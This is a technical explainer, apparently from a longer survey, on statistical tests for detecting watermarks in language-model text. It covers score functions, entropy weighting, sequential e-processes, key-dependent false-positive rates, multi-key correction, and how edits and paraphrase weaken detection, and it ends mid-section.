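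R = −min over θ ≥ 0 of [θ · E₀ h(r) + ln max E₁ e^(−θh(r))].

E₀ is the average for unmarked text and E₁ is the average for watermarked text. The maximum is over all allowed distributions. The best score function has the largest R.

The worst distribution is the most concentrated one. If Δ is below 1/2, it has one token with probability 1 − Δ and one with probability Δ. The proof shows that, for any increasing h, the average E₁ e^(−h(r)) is a convex function of the token probabilities. A convex function reaches its maximum at a corner of the allowed region, and every corner is a rearrangement of this distribution. The optimal score is the log-density of r for these two tokens:

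h(r) = ln( r^(Δ/(1−Δ)) + r^((1−Δ)/Δ) ).

| Keyed value r | −ln(1 − r) | Optimal score, Δ = 0.1 | Optimal score, Δ = 0.01 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.11 | −0.256 | −0.023 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | −0.075 | −0.007 |
| 0.9 | 2.30 | 0.319 | −0.001 |
| 0.99 | 4.61 | 0.648 | 0.315 |
| 0.999 | 6.91 | 0.689 | 0.645 |

Multiplying all scores by a constant doesn't affect detection, so only the shapes of the columns matter. Unlike Aaronson's score, the optimal score levels off at ln 2, or 0.69, because with two candidates no keyed value is more than twice as likely with the watermark as without it. For Δ = 0.01, the optimal score mostly counts keyed values near or above 0.99, and a value of 0.9 has almost no effect.

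How much the optimal score improves on Aaronson's depends on how predictable the text is. At Δ = 0.1, the formula gives R = 0.0288 for the optimal score and 0.0265 for Aaronson's, so the optimal score needs about 8% less text. At Δ = 0.01, the values are 0.0019 and 0.0010, so it needs almost 50% less. Both calculations assume the worst-case distribution at every position.

The framework also explains why Aaronson's score, −ln(1 − r), has done better in practice than scores based on ln r. Aaronson's score is provably more efficient when Δ is between 0.001 and 0.178, while ln r is provably more efficient at larger Δ. To find out which case is typical, the researchers ran ChatGPT-3.5-turbo on twenty prompts and recorded the highest token probability at 4,997 positions. This probability was above 0.82, the range that favours Aaronson's score, at 57% of the positions.

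In the same data, the top token had a probability of at least 0.999 at 19% of positions, so no useful Δ holds for a whole text. If only a fraction of positions meets the assumption, the guaranteed R shrinks in proportion to that fraction.

Besides the key, the detector needs a value for Δ, and a bad choice can make it miss many more watermarked texts. Ma tested three published settings (0.1, 0.01 and 0.005) on simulated 100-token texts with six patterns of predictability. In its worst case, each setting had a miss rate 23 to 68 percentage points higher than that of the best detector tested.

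### Lattimore's power-law test

Lattimore proposed a score in March 2026 that requires no choice of Δ:

S(r) = min(1/√ε, 1/√(1 − r)) − (2 − √ε), with ε = ln(1/δ)/n.

Here δ is the false-positive rate and n is the number of scored tokens. The subtracted constant makes the average score zero for unmarked text. The score grows much faster than a logarithm until it reaches a cap. For 5,000 tokens and δ = 0.1%, keyed values of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 give 3.2, 10 and 26.9 before the subtraction. The last is the cap, which applies to all keyed values above 0.9986.

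The idea comes from goodness-of-fit tests, which check whether a set of numbers could come from a given distribution. Such a test counts the keyed values above each level and compares the count with the number expected by chance. Lattimore's score gives similar importance to the bands from 1/2 to 3/4, 3/4 to 7/8, and so on towards 1. The narrowest bands contain most of the evidence from rare tokens.

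Suppose that at every position one token has probability 1 − β and another has a small probability β. The average excess of Aaronson's score is then roughly proportional to the entropy H, which is about β ln(1/β). The excess of Lattimore's score is proportional to √β, which is much larger when β is small. The number of tokens needed for detection varies with the inverse square of the excess, so it is of order 1/H² for Aaronson's test and about 1/H, apart from logarithmic factors, for Lattimore's. Lattimore argues that no score with a light tail, such as an exponential one, can achieve the 1/H scaling.

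For β = 0.01 and 5,000 tokens, Lattimore's score has an excess of about 0.067 standard deviations per token, compared with 0.048 for Aaronson's. Lattimore's score would therefore need roughly half as many tokens, about the same reduction as the optimal score for Δ = 0.01 gives.

Lattimore also proves that no detector without access to the model can do much better. His lower bound on the number of tokens needed for detection applies to any watermark that preserves each token's probability, and it matches what his test achieves up to logarithmic factors. The proof assumes that the next-token distributions at different positions are independent draws from the same source. It also treats all tokens as interchangeable, to represent a detector that knows nothing about the model.

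Real text doesn't fit these assumptions, since open and forced choices come in clusters. The gain also disappears when most tokens are completely forced. If a share β of the positions offers two equally likely words and the rest offer no choice, both tests need about 1/β² tokens, and the logarithmic factor makes Lattimore's guarantee the weaker one. In his brief trials, for which he gives no figures, the new test did better than Aaronson's on synthetic examples like this one but slightly worse on language data.

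The test needs only the key, but its p-value has no simple formula, so the detector has to find the threshold by simulating unmarked texts of the same length. A service could also run both tests, each at half the intended false-positive rate.

### Weighting tokens by entropy

A detector that can recognise open positions has a larger advantage. In the earlier example, where one position in ten was open, leaving out the forced positions cut the required length from 7,800 tokens to 930.

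A weighted test is still valid if the weights depend only on the text and not on the keyed values. In unmarked text, the words are independent of the key, so the weights are fixed numbers and each score still follows the exponential distribution.

The detector for TextSeal, Meta's watermark, runs an auxiliary language model over the text to estimate the entropy H_i at each position i. Sander and colleagues turn this into a weight between 0.1 and 1:

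w_i = 0.1 + 0.9 · (H_i − H_min)/(H_max − H_min),

where H_min and H_max are the lowest and highest entropies in the text. The detector then adds up w_i s_i. Under the null hypothesis, this total has mean Σw_i and variance Σw_i², but it no longer follows an exact Gamma distribution. The detector uses the Gamma distribution with the same mean and variance, which has

shape = (Σw_i)²/Σw_i² and scale = Σw_i²/Σw_i.

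TextSeal samples with two keys, so its own formulas contain an extra factor for the variance.

Suppose a text has 200 scored tokens, of which 20 are open choices between two equally likely words and 180 are forced. The watermark adds an average of 0.5 to the score of each open choice, which raises the expected plain sum from 200 to 210. A sum of 210 has a p-value of 0.24. With a weight of 1 for the open choices and 0.1 for the forced tokens, the expected total is 48 with the watermark and 38 without it. The standard deviation without the watermark falls from 14.1 to 4.7, so a total of 48 has a p-value of 0.022.

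Sander and colleagues measured the benefit on answers to ELI5 questions by Qwen3.5-27B, a model with 27 billion parameters.

| Source of the weights | Median p-value | Time per token | Extra graphics memory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.6 × 10^−5 | 0.007 ms | none |
| Compressed 0.8-billion-parameter model | 6 × 10^−7 | 0.115 ms | 1.4 GB |
| The 27-billion-parameter model itself | 6 × 10^−9 | 0.213 ms | 50.1 GB |

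The small model provides a useful part of the gain and uses a small fraction of the memory. *TextSeal2* reports that entropy weighting raised detection rates by 4 to 23 percentage points at 200 tokens. On one million unmarked Wikipedia passages of 256 tokens, the weighted test's measured false-positive rate never exceeded the stated rate.

The detector therefore needs the key and an auxiliary model with a suitable tokenizer. It usually doesn't have the prompt, which makes its estimates less accurate. If a user asked for a story about a particular village, the original model was almost certain to produce that village's name where a name was needed, but the auxiliary model would spread its probability over many possible names.

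TextOrca, the detector that Mistral published in December 2026, also uses a weighted sum of exponential scores. It sorts tokens into bins by probability and assigns weights to the bins, so it needs probability estimates in addition to the key. Its main difference from TextSeal's detector is the p-value. When all the weights are different, the exact probability that a weighted sum exceeds x is

Σ_i e^(−x/w_i) · ∏ w_i/(w_i − w_j),

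where the product runs over all j other than i. With two tokens weighted 1 and 0.1, this is 1.11e^(−x) − 0.11e^(−10x).

Sander and colleagues avoided this formula because nearly equal weights produce huge terms of opposite sign, whose sum a computer can't calculate accurately. Bins help because the scores of tokens with the same weight add up to a single scaled Gamma variable. Mistral describes its p-values as conservative, meaning the real false-positive rate does not exceed the stated rate. The method requires no calibration on sample texts.

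TextOrca detected 91–95% of 256-token outputs from different versions of Keyrings, Mistral's watermark, at a target false-positive rate of 0.1%. These rates depend on the sampler as well as the detector. In a fairer test of the detector, on text watermarked with TextSeal, TextOrca detected more of the watermarked responses than TextSeal's own entropy-weighted detector.

### Averaging over unknown probabilities

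Ma's predictive likelihood ratios avoid both the auxiliary model and the single choice of Δ. They average over many possible next-token distributions instead of preparing for the worst one. In one version, the top token has probability 1 − Δ and J other tokens share the rest equally. The density of r is then

r^(Δ/(1−Δ)) + J · r^(J/Δ − 1).

For each combination of Δ and J, the detector multiplies the densities of all the keyed values in the text. It then averages these products with weights fixed in advance. The result is a Bayes factor, which measures how much better the watermark explains the keyed values than chance does. If Δ is the same throughout a text, the values of Δ that fit the early tokens count for more when the detector evaluates later tokens.

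In a simulation with a vocabulary of 1,000 tokens, Ma drew a random Δ between 0.001 and 0.5 for each text and divided the remaining probability equally among the other 999 tokens. With thresholds set for a 5% false-positive rate, the new detector missed 7 of 5,000 watermarked texts at 700 tokens, while the best older score, the optimal one for Δ = 0.005, missed 31.

This simulation favours the new method, because the texts came from the family of distributions that the detector assumes. Averaging protects against a bad choice of Δ, but on outputs from two public models, the best older score usually separated marked and unmarked texts better.

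### Checking a text as it arrives

An e-process lets a detector check a stream of text after every token and stop at any time without raising the false-positive rate.

Luo, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Online LLM Watermark Detection via Rao-Blackwellized E-Processes*, build one from Aaronson's score. For an unmarked token, the average of e^(λs) is 1/(1 − λ) for any λ between 0 and 1. Multiplying by (1 − λ) therefore gives a factor with average 1, and the product over n tokens is

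M = (1 − λ)^n · e^(λS).

The detector flags the text when M reaches 1/α, where α is the intended false-positive rate. It needs only the key and stores only n and S.

If a text has 200 scored tokens and a total score of 260, and λ is set to 0.23 in advance, M is about 1,860. The text is therefore flagged at any false-alarm rate down to about one in 1,860. The ordinary Gamma test gives a p-value of one in 21,000 for the same total. The test based on M gives weaker evidence because it has to remain valid no matter when testing stops.

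In return, the detector can often stop early. When every position offers two equally likely words and the false-positive rate is 0.1%, the ordinary test needs a fixed 93 tokens to detect 90% of texts. With the best λ, the sequential test needs up to about 120 tokens to match that rate, but it stops after about 75 on average.

If watermarked tokens have an average score of μ, the best λ is 1 − 1/μ. The value of μ isn't known in advance, but the detector can estimate it from earlier tokens. The test stays valid because the λ used for each token depends only on the tokens before it. Alternatively, the detector can run several values of λ in parallel and average the results.

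Luo and colleagues tested both versions on 500 news prompts with OPT-1.3B and GPT-Neo-1.3B, another small public model. Both versions kept the false-positive rate below the intended 5% when checking after every token. The ordinary sums had false-positive rates far above 5% under the same repeated checking.

Su and colleagues describe a larger family of tests that multiply the evidence at each token by f(1 − r), where f is any decreasing function that averages 1 between 0 and 1. The detector can choose a new f for each token based on the earlier tokens. Their recommended test averages two such processes. One multiplies by 1 − λ + λs, and the other uses a decreasing step function fitted to the keyed values seen so far.

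In 500 repetitions with OPT-1.3B, this average detected roughly as many texts as the ordinary sums. At a temperature of 0.5, it did better than the best sum at some text lengths. Its miss rate also kept falling as the texts got longer, unlike the sums' miss rates. Luo and colleagues found their simpler versions competitive in detection and much faster to compute.

Ma's Bayes factor is also an e-process if the program calculates the densities exactly. All these guarantees hold only if the keyed values of unmarked text behave like fresh random numbers, which repeated windows can prevent.

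### Finding marked passages in a mixed document

A person may paste one generated paragraph into a long report they wrote. Every human-written token adds noise, as a forced token does. A test of the whole document can miss the paragraph, and a positive result doesn't show where it is.

TextSeal's detector searches for marked passages using overlapping windows of 50, 100, 200 tokens and so on, each starting half a window after the previous one of the same length. For a document of n tokens and a shortest window of 50, this gives about 4n/50 windows, far fewer than the roughly n²/2 possible passages. The detector ranks the windows by their total scores and calculates p-values for the best ones. It can also combine up to five separate passages.

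Searching many windows requires a correction, just as testing many keys does. A 12,000-token document has about 960 windows. The detector multiplies the best window's p-value by 960, and then by 3 because it also tries the whole document and combinations of passages. A p-value of 10^−8 becomes 3 × 10^−5, which is still strong evidence.

Sander and colleagues inserted watermarked answers of 400 tokens into Wikipedia text. The whole-document test failed to reach a p-value of 0.01 once the document exceeded about 4,000 tokens. The search still gave p-values below 10^−4 at 12,000 tokens, where 3.3% of the text was marked. In a document of 8,000 tokens, the search also worked when they split the answer into two or three pieces, but it lost most of its advantage with five pieces of 80 tokens each.

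Scattered passages are hard to find because the number of possible combinations of windows grows quickly with the number of passages. Sander and colleagues estimate that 800 marked tokens with an average score of 1.2, split into five pieces, could be found in a document of 100,000 tokens. This seems too optimistic. Without entropy weights, the five pieces together would have a p-value of about 5 × 10^−8, but there are almost 3 × 10^17 ways to choose five of the document's 8,000 windows.

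After the detector flags a document, it marks the passages more precisely by averaging the scores of neighbouring tokens and highlighting stretches with a high average. This step doesn't correct for the number of places it examines, so the false-positive rate applies to the decision about the document, not to each highlighted sentence.

### Estimating the marked share

The average score doesn't show how much of a document the model wrote, which some users may want to know. An average of 1.05 could mean that the model wrote everything but had few choices, or that it wrote a tenth of the text and chose between two equally likely words each time.

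Low keyed values are more informative, because watermarked tokens rarely have them. Suppose a document has 1,000 scored tokens, of which half are unmarked and half are marked choices between two equally likely words. About 50 of the unmarked tokens have a keyed value below 0.1, but only about 5 of the marked ones do, for a total of about 55. A fully unmarked document would have about 100, so the total suggests that 55% of this document is unmarked, close to the true 50%.

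Using only values below 0.02 reduces the bias, giving an expected estimate of 51%. But this estimate depends on only about ten tokens, so chance can easily change it by 15 percentage points. More advanced estimators use the whole distribution of keyed values and need fewer tokens for the same accuracy.

No estimator based on r can detect marked tokens where the model had little or no choice. The estimate is therefore closer to the share of tokens that the model both wrote and had a real choice about, which can be much lower than the full share it wrote.

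The keyed values of the tokens that weren't chosen can also help detection. Suppose each position has only two candidate tokens, and neither ever has a probability above 0.9. The watermark divides each candidate's keyed exponential value by its probability and chooses the candidate with the smaller result. One candidate is at most nine times as likely as the other, so the chosen token's exponential value can't be more than nine times the other's. Unmarked text breaks this limit by chance at one position in ten on average, while marked text never does. Ten times the number of violations is therefore an unbiased estimate of the number of unmarked tokens, even though the detector doesn't know the exact probabilities.

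## When the stated false-positive rate does not hold

The Gamma test's false-positive rate is exact only under certain conditions:

- The pseudorandom function produces independent numbers, spread evenly between 0 and 1.
- The author of the text had no contact with these numbers.
- Each scored token adds a keyed value that the total doesn't already contain.
- The detector tests one key, and that key is a fresh random draw for every text.

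A good pseudorandom function, computed with enough precision, produces suitable numbers. The condition on the author can fail when someone copies a few sentences from a marked answer. Those sentences keep their high keyed values, so the detector may flag an essay that the person otherwise wrote alone. The remaining conditions fail in ordinary use because texts repeat phrases, services use the same key for millions of texts, and some services test many keys at once.

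### Repeated phrases

A token that recurs after the same window gets the same score, so a detector that adds both scores counts one random number as two pieces of evidence.

If a person types one word over and over until the text has 200 scored tokens, those tokens all have the same window and the same score s, so the total is 200s. The threshold for a 1% false-positive rate at this length is 234.4, which the total exceeds whenever s is above 1.172. That requires a keyed value above 0.69, which happens for 31% of keys.

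Milder repetition also makes the stated false-positive rate much less reliable. If one pair of window and token occurs 40 times, as it might in a long bulleted list, every copy gets the same score s, and together they add 40 × s to the total. This contribution has a standard deviation of 40, compared with 6.3 for the sum of 40 independent scores.

| Unmarked text with 200 scored tokens | Keys that flag it at a stated rate of 1% | Keys that flag it at a stated rate of one in a million |
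| --- | --- | --- |
| No repeated pairs | 1% | 0.0001% |
| One pair 40 times, all others once | 16% | 6% |
| A ten-token phrase 20 times | 27% | 12% |
| One word throughout | 31% | 25% |

A stricter threshold barely helps, because a single lucky keyed value is enough to exceed it.

Human authors repeat themselves too. *Optimal Detection for Language Watermarks with Pseudorandom Collision* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives examples from literature, including Mark Antony's funeral speech in *Julius Caesar*, which repeats phrases of seven and nine tokens. With a window of three tokens, a repeated nine-token phrase produces six repeated pairs of window and next token. The problem is worse in formatted text. In *Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models*, an ordinary Wikipedia article on a genus of insects had a p-value of 10^−21 in a green-list test because the same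 formatting tokens kept recurring.

### Counting each pair once

*Three Bricks* tried two remedies. The first skips a token if the window before it has already occurred in the text. The second skips a token only if the same window and token have already occurred together, which is better because it leaves more tokens to score. If "was cold and" is followed once by "grey" and once by "wet", the detector can score both words, since each has its own keyed value.

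With this rule and the exact Gamma test, the measured false-positive rates matched the stated ones for every window length except zero. At length zero, each token has the same keyed value at every position, and the measured rate stayed slightly above the stated one.

The rule leaves fewer tokens to score. The phrase of ten tokens repeated 20 times now yields ten scores, and the detector compares their sum with a Gamma(10, 1) distribution. In the chatbot answers that *Three Bricks* tested, the detector scored an average of about 150 tokens with windows of one or four tokens, but only about 100 with a window of length zero.

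Cai and colleagues studied how much information a detector loses by discarding repeats. They call two positions that share their random numbers a pseudorandom collision. Their analysis groups positions by window, then divides each group by the token that appears. In the EXP watermark, all positions in a subgroup have the same keyed value, while different subgroups have independent values. The detector therefore has one number to work with per subgroup, even if the model chose the same token five times after the same window.

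They then looked for the best score against the least favourable next-token distributions, assuming that no token's probability exceeds 1 − Δ. For larger Δ, up to 1/2, the best score for a repeated pair is the same as for a pair that occurs once. For small Δ, it is

m·Δ / ((m − 1)(1 − Δ)) · ln r,

where m is the number of times the pair occurs (or the size of the vocabulary, if that is smaller). The factor in front of the logarithm falls from 2Δ/(1 − Δ) for two occurrences towards Δ/(1 − Δ) for many. Further copies therefore never justify adding the score again, and discarding them loses little. In between lies a range of Δ where the method finds no single worst case and gives no formula.

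In their simulations, detectors that counted every token flagged about 3% of unmarked texts when 15–20% of the text was repeated and the target false-positive rate was 1%. Counting each pair once brought the rate back to about 1%, and Aaronson's score also missed slightly fewer watermarked texts. On 2,000 human-written news texts, most of the detectors they tried had false-positive rates between 0.6% and 1.4% once repeats were removed.

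For some watermarks, scores remain dependent even after the detector removes exact repeats. With inverse-transform sampling, for example, different tokens after the same window share a random number, so their scores are still dependent.

### Right on average, wrong for one key

Even when the detector counts each pair once, the stated false-positive rate is correct only as an average over keys, but a service draws one key and uses it for every text.

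*AutoMark* (Gloaguen, Staab and Vechev, 2026) uses a deliberately bad detector to show how the false-positive rate across random keys can differ from the rate across texts under a single key. The key randomly sorts the vocabulary into 100 classes, and the detector flags a text if its last token belongs to the first class. For any given text, this happens under only 1% of keys. But under a key that puts the full stop in the first class, the detector flags most human writing.

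Dao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are AI Watermarks Valid?*, call a test marginally valid if its false-positive rate is correct on average over keys, and conditionally valid if it is correct for the key in use. A test can be marginally valid without being conditionally valid. If 90% of keys never flag a human text and the other 10% flag one in ten, the average false-positive rate is 1%, but a service using one of the worse keys wrongly flags 10% of human texts.

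To measure how much the false-positive rate varies between keys, Dao and colleagues drew 1,000 random keys for each watermark. They took the first 1,000 tokens of 10,000 documents from each of 12 text corpora, one of which they reserved for calibration. The target false-positive rate was 1%, and they called a key bad if it flagged more than 1.5% of the unmarked texts in a corpus. With 10,000 texts, a key whose true rate is 1% has less than a 0.1% chance of exceeding 1.5% by chance alone.

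For the EXP watermark with a one-token window and a target of 1%, the false-positive rate averaged over keys never exceeded 0.95% on any corpus. Yet the share of bad keys ranged from 4.6% on Europarl, the proceedings of the European Parliament, to 14.7% on FreeLaw, a collection of legal texts. Repetition within texts can't explain the bad keys, because it would have raised the average as well. The problem also occurs at a target of 5%, where up to 12.0% of keys had false-positive rates above 7.5%.

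Earlier checks could not detect that the false-positive rate varies by key. *Three Bricks* pooled results from ten keys, so high rates under some keys offset low rates under others. Gloaguen and colleagues tested each key separately, and the version of Aaronson's scheme they used as a baseline failed their check.

### Why common phrases make a key bad

With a one-token window, the detector scores pairs such as "of the", and many of these pairs occur in almost every English text. A key assigns each pair a fixed value. If it gives "the" a value of 0.99 after "of", every text that contains "of the" scores 4.6 for that pair instead of the average of 1. Counting the pair only once per text doesn't help, because it gets the same score in every other text that contains it.

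As an invented example, suppose every text in a collection contains 700 different pairs, 30 of which occur in all the texts. The 1% threshold for 700 scores is 763. The 30 shared pairs add 30 to the total on average over keys. Under a key that gives them 41, every text's expected total is 11 higher, and the detector flags 2.4% of the texts. Under a key that gives them 20, it flags 0.3%. The false-positive rate averaged over all keys is still 1%, but it exceeds 1.5% for about 15% of keys. A few dozen shared pairs are therefore enough to produce about as many bad keys as the experiment found, although in real text some pairs are more common than others.

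If this explanation is right, a key that is bad on one corpus should often be bad on another that uses the same phrases. Dao and colleagues found this pattern: corpora that shared more four-token sequences also shared more bad keys. They then repeated the test with a four-token window:

| Corpus | Bad keys, one-token window | Bad keys, four-token window |
| --- | --- | --- |
| C4 (web pages) | 10.4% | 0.0% |
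| Wikipedia | 13.8% | 0.0% |
| Python code | 11.0% | 2.7% |
| Nemotron-CC (web pages from one topic cluster) | 14.5% | 2.3% |

The average correlation between a key's rates on different corpora fell from 0.33 to 0.01. With a four-token window, the detector scores sequences of five tokens, and few such sequences occur in a large share of ordinary texts, so no single sequence can change a key's results much. Many code files, however, contain the same licence header or template word for word, and these long shared passages give the key a fixed advantage or disadvantage even with a four-token window. The same applies to OpenAI's textGrain, which also uses the four preceding tokens. In the researchers' reimplementation, no keys were bad on C4, but 4.4% were bad on code.

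A longer window is therefore a good remedy for ordinary prose, at the price of a signal that edits destroy more easily.

### Setting the threshold from sample texts

A service knows its own key, so it could measure the scores of unmarked texts under that key and set the threshold accordingly. With m sample texts, the calibrated p-value of a new text is

(1 + number of samples with a p-value at least as low) / (m + 1).

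This corrects for the key scoring some common phrases unusually high or low by chance. It is valid if the new text comes from the same distribution as the samples or, more precisely, if the new text and the samples are exchangeable (their order carries no information).

Dao and colleagues calibrated each key on 10,000 C4 passages and then tested it on other texts. The results for the EXP watermark with a one-token window were:

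| Test corpus | Bad keys with the Gamma threshold | Bad keys after calibration on C4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| C4, other passages | 10.4% | 0.2% |
| Wikipedia | 13.8% | 11.5% |
| FreeLaw | 14.7% | 19.9% |
| Python code | 11.0% | 23.8% |
| Europarl | 4.6% | 25.9% |

Calibration almost eliminates bad keys on C4, but makes the problem worse on code, legal texts and parliamentary proceedings. For example, a key may happen to give low scores to phrases common on the web. Calibration lowers its threshold to bring the false-positive rate on C4 up to 1%. If the key gives ordinary scores to phrases common in code, the lowered threshold flags too many unwatermarked programs, whereas the Gamma threshold would have been right for them.

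Even text from a single source changes over time. When the researchers calibrated on web text from one year and tested on later years between 2013 and 2025, the share of bad keys grew with the number of years in between. Frequent recalibration could reduce this effect, but essays, news, code and translations would still need separate samples, and the detector's operator often doesn't know which kind of text will come in.

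A detector without a formula for its p-value, such as the Bayesian detector for SynthID-Text, which uses a score learned from examples, depends entirely on calibration. After calibration on C4, the Bayesian detector flagged 34% of the Python passages on average, and all 1,000 keys were bad. Dao and colleagues suspect that the deployed product works in a similar way, but can't confirm it. The EXP watermark's failures are much milder, with an average false-positive rate of 1.15% on code after calibration.

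### A cutoff that protects against bad keys

A stricter p-value cutoff limits false positives without any samples. Its derivation uses Markov's inequality. A quantity that is never negative and has average μ exceeds a positive value a in at most a fraction μ/a of cases, because otherwise those cases alone would push the average above μ.

Let Q be the share of unmarked texts that a randomly drawn key flags when the cutoff is t. Because the Gamma test is valid on average over keys, the average of Q is at most t. Markov's inequality then gives

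P(Q > a) ≤ t/a.

Suppose the service accepts a false-positive rate of up to a under a good key, and a probability of at most δ of having drawn a worse key. The cutoff t = aδ satisfies both requirements, because it makes the right-hand side equal to δ. Even if a bad key flagged every text, the overall probability of a false alarm would be at most a + δ. To keep this sum at the target α with the least strict cutoff, the service should make the product aδ as large as possible. For a fixed sum, the product is largest when both numbers are α/2, so

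t = α²/4.

For a target of 1%, the cutoff is 0.0025%, so at most one key in 200 has a false-positive rate above 0.5%. Gloaguen and colleagues suggested the same kind of correction, multiplying each p-value by 1/δ. With δ = 5% and a target of 1%, the cutoff is 0.05%, which is easier to meet but allows one key in 20 to exceed the target.

The guarantee holds for any kind of text, even an untested one, but only for one kind at a time. A key that is safe for prose may be one of the rare bad keys for code. To cover ten corpora at once, the service could divide δ, and with it the cutoff, by ten. The detector must still count each repeated pair only once, because the derivation assumes a test that is valid on average.

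With the cutoff of α²/4, Dao and colleagues found no bad keys for the EXP watermark on any corpus. However, the cutoff reduced the detection rate from 98.6% to 95.3% on 1,000-token texts from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small public model, while calibration left it at 98.6%.

The stricter cutoff lowers the detection rate more for short texts, because they contain less evidence of the watermark. If the model chooses between two equally likely words at every position, the detector needs about 63 tokens to catch 90% of watermarked texts at a 1% cutoff. At the stricter cutoff, it catches only about a quarter of them at that length and needs about 141 tokens to catch 90%.

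No larger cutoff would give the same guarantee for every test that is valid on average. Dao and colleagues prove this with an artificial detector that concentrates all its low p-values on slightly more than a share δ of the keys. Real keys vary much less, so the cutoff is stricter than the EXP watermark needs on the texts tested so far. Some of the new watermarks that AI agents designed in *AutoMark* used a similar correction. Replacing it with one just strict enough to pass the empirical check raised detection of paraphrased text by 13 to 15 percentage points.

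The ordinary cutoff with a four-token window may be good enough for low-stakes uses such as filtering a large collection of web pages. When a detection could lead to an accusation against a student, missing a few watermarked texts is easier to accept than using a key that wrongly flags more people than the stated rate allows. Dao and colleagues recommend the stricter cutoff for such cases and ask developers to publish the false-positive rates of many individual keys on several corpora.

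### Testing many keys

If a detector tests an unmarked text against M independent user keys, each with a p-value cutoff of α, it flags the text for at least one key with probability 1 − (1 − α)^M. At α = 1%, this is 9.6% for ten keys, 63% for a hundred and over 99.99% for a thousand.

To bring the overall rate back to α, the detector can require a p-value below α/M (the Bonferroni correction). This works even if the keys are related, because the probability that at least one of several events occurs is never more than the sum of their probabilities. If the keys are independent, the slightly less strict cutoff 1 − (1 − α)^(1/M), the Šidák correction, makes the overall rate exactly α. With 1,000 keys and a target of 1%, the two cutoffs are nearly identical, at 0.001% and 0.001005%. At 200 scored tokens, either one raises the threshold for the total from 234.4 to about 266.

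*Three Bricks* measured the effect on tracing with simulated users and texts averaging 149 tokens. At an overall false-positive rate of one in a million, the detector traced 61% of EXP-marked texts to the right user among ten users, 51% among 1,000 and 46% among 10,000. The share fell by about five percentage points for each tenfold increase in the number of users. At this strict threshold, the detector almost never traced a marked text to the wrong user.

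Computing a new set of keyed values for every user would be slow, so *Three Bricks* generates one list of random numbers per window and shifts it by a different number of places for each user. The detector can then obtain all the users' scores from the same list, but it still has to correct for the number of users.

Fu and Russell proposed separate positions for a shared key and for user keys. They also tested a hybrid that flags a text only if both the shared score and the best user score exceed their thresholds. This reduces false alarms further, but a marked text must also pass both tests to be detected.

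The Markov argument also applies to a search over M keys. The average false-positive rate of the whole search is at most M times the cutoff for one key, so the protected cutoff becomes α²/(4M). For 1,000 users and a target of 1%, this cutoff is one in 40 million, and the threshold at 200 scored tokens rises to about 287.

This protects the people whose texts the detector checks, but the remaining errors still fall on some users more often than on others. In the invented collection with 30 shared pairs, one user's key might give these pairs a total of 41 and another's a total of 20. At a cutoff of 0.001% per key, unmarked texts would match the first user's key about 27 times as often as the second's. A service that traces texts to accounts therefore has another reason to use longer windows and to check the keys it hands out against ordinary writing.

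## What editing, paraphrase and retraining do to the signal

People often change a model's answer before they use it. Replacing one token damages up to h + 1 scores, its own and those of the next h tokens, whose windows contain it. The damaged scores become chance scores, which average 1 rather than zero.

Suppose someone changes "floor" to "carpet" in the sentence "The cat sat on the floor and fell asleep in the sun.", which has ten scores with h = 3. This damages the scores of that word and of the next three, "and", "fell" and "asleep". The window before "in" is "and fell asleep", so the score of "in" doesn't change. If the four damaged scores fall from the sentence's average of 2.39 to 1 each, the total drops from 23.9 to 18.3 and the p-value rises from 0.00045 to 0.013.

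Insertions and deletions do similar damage. An inserted token adds a chance-level score and changes the windows of the next h tokens, while a deletion removes one score and changes the next h windows. In both cases the detector realigns with the watermark after h tokens, because each window depends only on the tokens just before it.

Edits close together damage fewer scores than scattered ones. With h = 3, rewriting 20 consecutive tokens in the middle of a 200-token answer damages 23 scores. Replacing 20 tokens at random positions damages about 69.

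### The extra length that edits require

If someone replaces a random share e of the tokens, a score survives with probability (1 − e)^(h+1). The average excess per token shrinks by this factor, but the noise stays about the same. Since the required length varies with the inverse square of the excess, it grows by a factor of about

1/(1 − e)^(2(h+1)).

The table applies this to text in which the model chose between two equally likely tokens at every position. Without edits, the detector needs 93 tokens to catch 90% of such texts at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

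| Share of tokens replaced | Scores surviving, h = 1 | Tokens needed, h = 1 | Scores surviving, h = 3 | Tokens needed, h = 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100% | 93 | 100% | 93 |
| 5% | 90% | 110 | 81% | 140 |
| 10% | 81% | 140 | 66% | 210 |
| 25% | 56% | 280 | 32% | 850 |
| 50% | 25% | 1,300 | 6% | 20,000 |

The same rule gives the length of unedited text that would carry as much evidence as an edited text. With h = 3, a 200-token answer with 10% of its tokens replaced carries about as much evidence as 86 unedited tokens. With 25% replaced, it carries about as much as 20.

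### Measurements under word substitution

*TextSeal2* tested 1,000 answers of 200 tokens from Qwen3.5-9B, with a three-token window and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The schemes in the table are all related to Aaronson's, but leave part of each choice to fresh randomness. The textGrain figures come from Meta's reimplementation, because OpenAI had not published the code.

| Scheme | Unedited | 10% of words replaced | 20% replaced | Rewritten by a model |
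| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TextSeal | 82% | 46% | 16% | 3% |
| textGrain | 91% | 63% | 24% | 5% |
| TextSeal2, usual setting | 92% | 64% | 27% | 6% |
| TextSeal2, stronger setting | 94% | 71% | 31% | 7% |

These losses are about what the survival rule predicts. By that rule, a 200-token answer with a tenth of its words replaced should be about as detectable as 86 unedited tokens. At its usual setting, TextSeal2 detected 64% of these edited answers and 63% of unedited 100-token answers. The plain scheme, in which the key determines every choice, would probably detect slightly more edited answers than any row of the table shows, since a stronger setting improved detection both before and after editing.

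*AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”* (樊, 2026), a Chinese news report, gives figures that OpenAI published for its own version of textGrain at a target false-positive rate of 1%. In 400-token passages, detection fell from 92% to 66% when 10% of the words were replaced with synonyms, and to 17% when 25% were. The 17% is not directly comparable with the figure of about 80% for unedited 200-token passages, because those passages are shorter.

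textGrain is a variant and not the original EXP scheme, but its random numbers also depend on a window, of four tokens. If each swapped word is one token, 59% of the scores survive the lighter edit and 24% the heavier one. The 400 tokens are then worth about 140 and 23 unedited tokens, so a steep fall is to be expected. OpenAI itself cautions that strong results under ideal conditions do not guarantee "reliable detection in everyday use", as Rijo reports.

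### Estimating how much someone changed

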